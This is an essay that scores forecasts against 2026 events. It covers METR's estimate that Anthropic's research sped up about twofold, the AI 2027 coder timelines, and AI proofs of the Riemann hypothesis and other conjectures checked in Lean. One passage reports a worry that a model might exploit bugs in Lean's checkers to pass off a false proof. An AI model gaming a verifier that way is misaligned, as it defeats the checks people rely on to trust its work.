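The factors rise over time, but they also rise as the methods get weaker, so the table can't separate the two causes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to them.

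Measures of output are less subjective than opinions, but they also need interpreting. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone at least doubled each researcher's effective output if the new lines are as useful and concise as the old ones. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the condition is demanding because AI models can easily write more lines than a person would for the same function.

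### METR inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. The team, equal to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

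METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

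That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

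The scores of newer, unreleased models rule out the explanation that the whole change was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, after which progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could explain the change that way.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute.

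Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power used for research. For progress to become 2.5 times as fast with compute unchanged, labour would have to rise by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. If compute grew in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each would be enough. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for compute growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's 80% could still be right if Anthropic did not increase its research compute that much, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

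Readers can examine the benchmark index, but they have to take the 80% on trust because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. METR's independence makes its judgement more credible than a company's own announcement, and its willingness to publish the 1.4 figure counts in its favour.

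Anthropic's own statements changed over the same months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor overall, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold.

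In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis, but the one Anthropic used makes its statement partly a forecast, which later models could still prove wrong. METR's estimate of 1.9 concerns progress that had already happened. It is close to the threshold of two, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves it unclear whether the true figure is above or below two.

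Cotra argues that a doubling of the overall rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. Capabilities also depend on training compute, whose growth had not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have accelerated by a factor of more than two, perhaps up to three. If labour and experiments matter equally to that progress, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates today's increase at about ten times. This is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the first figure assumes that AI caused nearly all the acceleration and the second relies on the kind of self-report that METR's developers got wrong.

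### AI 2027's superhuman coder

AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. In its scenario, such a system exists by March 2027. A supplement on timelines specifies that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

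The authors later replaced this milestone with the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. The new milestone is easier to picture but less strict. A company might choose to keep its AI rather than its engineers because the AI did an enormous amount of routine work, even if the best engineers could still do some things the AI could not.

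*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. The update estimates that the length of task agents can finish doubles about every four months, down from five and a half, and Kokotajlo cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

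| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In August, then, all three thought the scenario's own date of March 2027 was probably too early, even for the less strict milestone.

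They also described a simple model that shows how much the forecast depends on the measurement of productivity. It assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 for the Automated Coder. So u − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

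Anthropic's staff survey gives a much earlier date. Staff reported a factor of 4 in April 2026, and the authors derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the surveys after allowing for an unusually strong model. Going from 3 to 19 takes 2.7 doublings, or a little over nine months, which puts the milestone at about January 2027. The forecast therefore shifts by more than a year depending on whether one believes engineers' reports of their own speed.

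METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly what follows if AI accounts for 80% of the rise in speed from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a factor that high by November 2026 was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. That is at least 4.6 bits of surprise, more than Christiano got from the olympiad gold. Others who expected a slower pace also did poorly. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

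The authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder because the system must choose research questions as well as write code. Their simple extrapolations give a date between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and their full model, once adjusted to match METR's estimates, gives February 2027.

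Such a large revision deserves some caution because METR's report was its biggest single source. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project had put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, full automation of coding would have begun a rise to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project later raised the figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Three months after that, they found that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Overall pace and acceleration due to AI are different measures, so both findings could be right. But the acceleration finding depends heavily on METR's guess about AI's share. If Tadepalli is right, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 times to less than 1.5 times.

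### Has anyone built one?

No public AI system had met AI 2027's definition by December 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. Doing so would take more than coding, but the company's figures also showed gaps in engineering. According to Huxiu, Claude's success rate on complex engineering tasks had risen from 26% to 76% in six months. It still failed on about a quarter of them, so it couldn't do everything the best engineer does, unless the best engineer fails on those tasks too.

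Later internal models were surely better, but outsiders cannot test them. The best argument that one of them came close is based on Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. AI helps more with coding than with other parts of research, so the speedup for coding alone is probably higher, and might approach the factor of 20 that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder. But this argument relies on METR's least certain figure. It also concerns people who can correct the AI's mistakes and choose its tasks, whereas the definition requires a system that handles any coding task itself. In November, Lifland and colleagues, who have good reason to notice if their own milestone has arrived, still placed the next one in the future.

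The scenario's date of March 2027 has not passed, so the forecast can't yet be scored, but a late 2025 post by Greenblatt provides an intermediate check. He concluded that for Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to be right, AI would need to automate research engineering almost completely by December 2026. There has been no public sign of that. Greenblatt himself expected that AI might make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027, which looks too low if METR and Cotra are even roughly right.

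Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 was more modest. He expected models to run machine-learning experiments while people chose the direction. *When AI builds itself* describes much the same arrangement at Anthropic in mid-2026, where agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents while people remain in charge overall. This is the company's account of its own work, and few other employers had gone as far. Still, the division of labour he described had largely arrived about four years early in at least one leading laboratory. If *AI 2027* is right about the coming year, he will have overestimated how much of the work researchers would still do.

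## Forecasts about research mathematics and the open problems solved in 2026

Steinhardt's boldest claim about mathematics, that GPT2030 could automate almost all research in the field, is too vague to test. He also made a narrower, testable forecast about five theorem statements chosen at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% probability that GPT2030 would prove more of the five than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and would take less than the median time on the ones it proved.

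### Five theorems from a combinatorics journal

Nobody appears to have published such a test. A fair version would need recent theorems, because the journal is free online and a model may have seen older ones in training. It would also need a whole department willing to spend days on the problems, and a time limit, which Steinhardt did not set.

The bar is lower than it sounds because most members of a large department don't work on combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks and colourings. The median professor might well prove none of five specialised theorems in a week, in which case the model would need only one. With a 13% chance on each theorem, its chance of proving at least one would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. If the median professor proved one, the model would need two, and a success rate of about 31% per theorem would give it even odds.

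The closest evidence comes from harder problems. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's top tier, which is graded only on the final answer, and two of the 68 open Erdős problems, which require a proof. A theorem already published in a journal should be much easier than an open problem, because it is known to be true and to have a proof short enough to publish. No professors took either test, so the results don't provide the comparison Steinhardt described.

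A leading model of late 2026 would very probably still pass his test. The main doubt is reliability, because companies announce the problems their models solve, whereas a random draw would also include problems they are bad at. If a model did pass, the ability arrived about four years earlier than forecast.

### Dates for famous problems

Other forecasters chose famous problems, whose outcomes are easier to recognise. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' combined forecast was that it would take more than twenty years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem like those that carry the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prizes. This was one of the most distant tasks on the survey's list.

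Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, expected much faster progress. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, they extended current trends to 2030 and beyond. One of them said it would not be that surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, within five years. In the scenario they considered most likely, AI would have basically solved one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. Mathematicians would point it in the right direction, and the AI would do most of the work.

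The Metaculus crowd's forecast was closer to the survey's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the crowd's forecast date for a proof was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the proof appeared. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't update their forecasts regularly, so the crowd's real view in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

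### From single steps to whole conjectures

In 2025, AI contributed to research mathematics mostly by improving known constructions or supplying steps in other people's arguments. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has language models propose and revise programs, found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. In September, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, credited GPT-5 with a key step in a proof about quantum computing. AI had solved a few open problems by early 2026, when Epoch AI asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, for the hardest problem AI could solve, but he still considered an olympiad gold medal a good baseline.

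The pace changed in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* calls it the biggest conjecture in which AI had yet played a role. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more refutations by the end of the month, including one of a 153-year-old claim.

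| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Jacobian conjecture | Disproved | Claude Fable 5, with Alpöge |
| July | Dinitz–Garg–Goemans and Maxwell conjectures | Disproved | AI systems |
| 1 August | Ten long-standing problems | Solved or substantially advanced | OpenAI's Astra, before release |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Solved | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture, L = BPL and 370 others | Solved or advanced | OpenAI |
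| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Proved | AI system |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Claude, with Alpöge |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Proved | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | Shown to be exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |

The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is on the Clay institute's list. OpenAI's solution came in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November.

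OpenAI released its October results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) picks out about a dozen of the 372 results. One shows that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory (L = BPL). Others give algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that very slightly beat a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

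Two of the November results show how quickly the questions got harder. Multiplying two n by n matrices the way schools teach it takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen cut this to about n^2.81, and by 2026 the best exponent was about 2.37. OpenAI's October release brought it down to 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes the sequel, a proof that no method can do better. He had not expected anyone to rule out an exponent of 2 much more easily than they could prove P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of computer science. (It asserts that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding them.)

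The VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, compares how hard it is to compute two formulas, the determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Both take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products. The determinant also gives half the products a minus sign, which makes it much easier to compute. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the permanent of an n by n grid needs at least exp((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, up to a constant in the exponent. Since n^k equals exp(k log n), this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's version, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number of steps actually needed may be far higher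 than either bound.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a list of variables, each of which can take one of k values, and a list of constraints on pairs of variables. In each constraint, the value of one variable determines the value of the other, as in x − y = 3 (mod 7). If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and using the constraints to work out the values of the variables linked to it.

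The puzzle becomes much harder when a few constraints have to fail. In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can, if there are enough possible values. He conjectured the same for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

The conjecture matters because it would limit how closely efficient methods can approximate the best solutions to many other problems. The Max Cut problem, for example, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An efficient method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If Khot was right, guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP exactly.

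OpenAI's proof of the conjecture came with a version in Lean. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that the argument rests on a new error-detecting code, which writes a value so redundantly that a few spot checks reveal any tampering. Such a proof must show that genuine codewords nearly always pass the checks and that anything very different usually fails. Researchers had used two standard codes, the long code and the short code. OpenAI's code differs from both, and has a recursive construction that Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness".

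She also reported that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She had to ask Astra to gather the two basic claims about the code from different parts of the text. Many of the citations were irrelevant. But the paper also proves the main consequences, including the one for Max Cut, without relying on the conjecture.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists who were also working on the problem hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

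Experts had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true before it was proved. Two other results went against expert opinion. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. Most researchers expected a negative answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The problem is whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could look things up in a suitable table. OpenAI's model proved that it could.

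### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function extends the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers s. Apart from a well-understood set, its zeros, the points where it equals zero, all have a real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that these other zeros all have a real part of 1/2, which would put them on one line, the critical line.

The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β can cause an error of roughly X^β in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to X. For X = 10²⁴, β = 1/2 means an error of around 10¹², while β = 7/8 could mean an error of around 10²¹. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore give the best possible bound on the error.

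AI systems had already made two advances on the Riemann Hypothesis. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to attempt a proof. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model instead raised the lower bound on the share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that by early October an AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line, so the real parts must be between 1/8 and 7/8. One mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought a result of that kind was "complete science fiction".

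Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November. His account begins with a parallel hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems, that mathematicians proved in the twentieth century. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts the points on a curve in three steps:

1. Build an auxiliary function that is zero at every one of the N points.
2. Arrange for it to have a repeated zero at each point, M times over.
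3. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N × M is at most D, and N is at most D/M.

More repeats of the zeros give a tighter bound. The argument uses derivatives to get these repeats, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so there had been no simple way to transfer it to ordinary primes.

Alpöge started from an argument in OpenAI's October release, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He saw how to combine it with another idea in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. The chain can serve as M, with each lift adding one repeat. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge expected that line alone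 to astonish other mathematicians.

The work took less than six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the problem, which he had dreamed of solving since childhood, and supplied the plan. By his own account, he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, particularly the theory used in the later parts, where Claude went well beyond his understanding. He released the proof only in Lean because the version in ordinary language had passed 250,000 pages.

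This division of labour is almost exactly what the Epoch AI podcast had described for the end of the decade. The proof is therefore not an example of a model choosing and solving such a problem alone. But the mathematician involved could not have carried out the later steps and did not do most of the work.

### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Claude had already produced Lean code on this scale in September, when it translated the known 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines in 11 days, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Unlike the Fermat code, the Riemann code was the only complete version of its proof that outsiders could examine, so they had to rely on checking the code to know whether the proof was correct.

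Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four requirements, which volunteers tested within about a day:

1. The statement must be the right one. Experts had already vetted a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement and not a similar-looking one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
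4. Every step must be valid. Lean's own checking program, the kernel, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Using several checkers was a reasonable precaution. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that for a short time people found many in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some users worried that an AI might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being asked, but he wrote a checker whose own correctness has a formal proof, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

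Individual mathematicians repeated the verification. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives results from two independently written kernels, obtained on the day of the announcement. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these kernels checked 1,484,729 declarations without an error. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proofs use no other unproved assumptions. These checks give much stronger assurance than a referee can by reading a long paper written by a human.

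### How the forecasts scored

The table measures each forecast against the first result that fits it.

| Forecast | When made | Forecast date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues: a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | 2023 | After 2043 | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI podcast: one famous problem | 2025 | By 2030 | September 2026 at the latest |
| Epoch AI podcast: Riemann hypothesis "not that surprising" | 2025 | By 2030 | November 2026 |
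| Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 |
| Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | About 2035 | November 2026 |

Turning a median date into a rough probability for 2026 requires an assumption. Suppose the Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2045 in July, 19 years away, and thought a proof had the same chance of arriving each month until it came. They would then have given a proof about a 1.5% chance of arriving in the next five months. On that assumption, the proof carries about 6 bits of surprise, more than the olympiad gold did for the XPT superforecasters. The forecasters may have expected progress to speed up later, which would have made their near-term probability even lower.

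Claude did worse than the crowd. Asked for the chance of a proof within about 40 days, it gave 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. The penalty for this forecast is 11 bits. As Mowshowitz notes, Claude failed to treat the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether a problem from 1859 will be solved within weeks unless something has happened.

The Epoch AI podcast has the best record here, although it gave no probabilities. If "most likely story" meant 50%, the outcome carried one bit of surprise. The podcast was unusually accurate about how a person and a model would share the work, but it underestimated how many problems would be solved, predicting only one famous problem in five years.

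Forecasters may have since overcorrected. The price of a real-money bet that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within days of the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but considered the jump an overreaction. He also objected to a 16% price on a bet that there would be a verified answer within 37 days.

### How many problems fell

To measure how much of mathematics was within AI's reach more broadly than famous examples can, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

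AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, 100 problems should yield about 0.35 solutions in six months, so 32 is roughly 90 times the old pace. The same half-life implies about 21 solutions in 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's finding that fewer than 32 were solved between 1992 and 2025. Both counts depend on which problems people remember and discuss, but that kind of bias can't plausibly explain a factor of 90.

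In djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support the idea, suggested by the three refutations of July, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. The idea was plausible because a counterexample can be short and easy to check, and a machine can search through far more candidates than a person.

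Failures are harder to count because companies seldom publish them. OpenAI chose its ten August problems from those with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said the successful runs cost about $2,000, which Willison (2026) takes to be the limit for each problem. He pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, which would mean at least 200 attempts for the ten successes. The commenter also noted that OpenAI had tried the Millennium problems and failed. The same comment includes a firmer figure from August, when AI had solved three of the 50 problems on an Epoch AI list of open questions, mostly the less interesting ones.

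A 5% success rate would be extraordinary on problems that specialists have failed to solve for a decade, though it would be poor on homework. The low rate still matters for Steinhardt's claim about automating research, because a mathematician who needs a particular lemma can't replace it with one that is easier for the model.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this complaint because mathematicians had put it at the top of their list of open problems for generations, whereas companies chose many of the other successes after the fact. In Mowshowitz's post, Yudkowsky argues that one could reasonably suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, until it solved the one people had most often named in advance.

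### Did contest skill carry over to research?

In 2025, critics could reasonably object that olympiad medals were weak evidence of an AI's ability to do research, because nobody knows in advance that a research problem has a short solution, and a proof may need entirely new concepts.

The objection was right about the models of 2025. The systems that won gold that July did not later settle famous conjectures, and in early 2026 Litt still used the olympiad as his baseline for AI. In September 2026, performance on problems with known answers was still an unreliable guide to performance on open problems, as the gap between Astra's results on FrontierMath and on the Erdős problems showed.

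The objection failed as a prediction of how long the gap would last. The first refutations of well-known conjectures came only a year after the olympiad golds, and the Riemann proof came 16 months after the golds. The proofs also have the features that olympiad solutions lack. The Unique Games argument introduces a new code, and the Riemann argument joins several advanced theories into a chain far longer than any human proof.

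Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the models' success in research came from the skills that won the contest medals. Later models had more training of many kinds, and the same method may improve both contest and research performance without one skill causing the other. The assumption that research would need a different sort of system, or decades more work, was wrong.

### Proof without understanding

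On 11 September 2026, before the October release and the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a stand-in for the real goal of mathematics, understanding, and that AI companies harm the field when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

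The October release strongly supported this argument. A day later, according to Aaronson, humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Such a proof settles whether a statement is true, but readers who can't follow it don't learn why and can't use the idea elsewhere.

The Riemann proof has been checked more thoroughly than it has been understood. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein and three AI systems wrote a 265-page guide to it. The guide reduces the hypothesis to a main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further claims stated in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so readers who want certainty about them still have to rely on Lean.

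On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new Lean version of the proof, written with Claude. It is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and the independent checkers accepted it too. The shorter version does not yet explain the proof, but much less code now needs explaining. Alpöge had predicted that others would quickly simplify the argument.

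Mathematicians have also recognised real ideas in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, the study of long-run averages. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that he thought could not be further apart. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". Moshkovitz also expected to learn a lot from the strange proof of her conjecture.

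Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who call each achievement unimpressive once AI has managed it. He recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solutions to Millennium problems as a reason for alarm. His complaint applies to anyone who now says that proving theorems was never a test of mathematical ability, but not to the Fields medallists, who acknowledged the achievement and objected to the goal.

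The dispute affects the score for only Steinhardt's broader claim, about automating almost all mathematics research. If research means producing understanding that people share, AI had not automated almost all of it by December 2026. Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to outdo most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, and a proof counts toward that forecast even if people don't enjoy reading it.

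### Choosing problems and judging ideas

Research also requires deciding which theorems are worth proving. In September, Tao (2026) warned on the social network Mastodon that good open problems might become scarce. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but hardly any lead to new insight. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. If models solve good problems faster than people can find new ones, choosing problems becomes the slow part of research.

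Solutions can create new problems, though. OpenAI's answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem shows that a suitable look-up table always exists, but not how to build one efficiently. Aaronson sees important uses for an efficient method. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof, by contrast, mostly closes a subject. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof rules out a class of large quantum speed-ups on random inputs that most researchers had never believed in.

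There is little direct evidence on whether models can judge which research is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking them to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

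The 60% was the best of several models' scores, and random guessing on the 92 pairs would reach 60% about one time in 25. The results are therefore consistent with no skill, and the November scores may not show a real decline. The results also come from a field in which experts often disagree about what good work looks like. Mathematical taste may be easier to learn, because a promising idea in mathematics eventually leads to a proof or fails to.

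The August work on the zeta function is a small piece of evidence on the other side. According to Anthropic, Claude could not prove the hypothesis it was given, but the attempt unintentionally produced a new bound. Claude then offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising a publishable result in a failed attempt takes some of a researcher's judgement, but much less than deciding what a field should work on next. In the best-documented case of 2026, the Riemann proof, a person had made that decision as a student.

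## Why some forecasts were close and others years too slow

Forecasters erred in both directions. The table lists the main forecasts roughly in the order people made them. "Too slow" means the forecaster underestimated the pace of AI progress, and "too fast" means the opposite.

| Forecast | Made | Median or probability | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MATH score, mid-2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow, 38 points |
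| Hypermind: MATH score, mid-2025 | August 2021 | 52% | 94.8% by January 2025 | Too slow, about 43 points |
| Christiano: olympiad gold by 2025 | February 2022 | 8% | Happened | Too slow, 3.6 bits |
| Steinhardt: MATH score, mid-2023 | July 2022 | 73% | 69.6% | Too fast, 3 points |
| Metaculus: MATH score, mid-2025 | July 2022 | 88% | 94.8% by January 2025 | Too slow, about 7 points |
| XPT superforecasters: olympiad gold by 2025 | October 2022 | 2.3% | Happened | Too slow, 5.4 bits |
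| Metaculus: olympiad gold | 2023 | 2028 | July 2025 | Too slow, 3 years |
| AI researchers: a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | 2023 | After 2043 | September 2026 | Too slow, 17 years or more |
| AI Digest survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast, 7 points |
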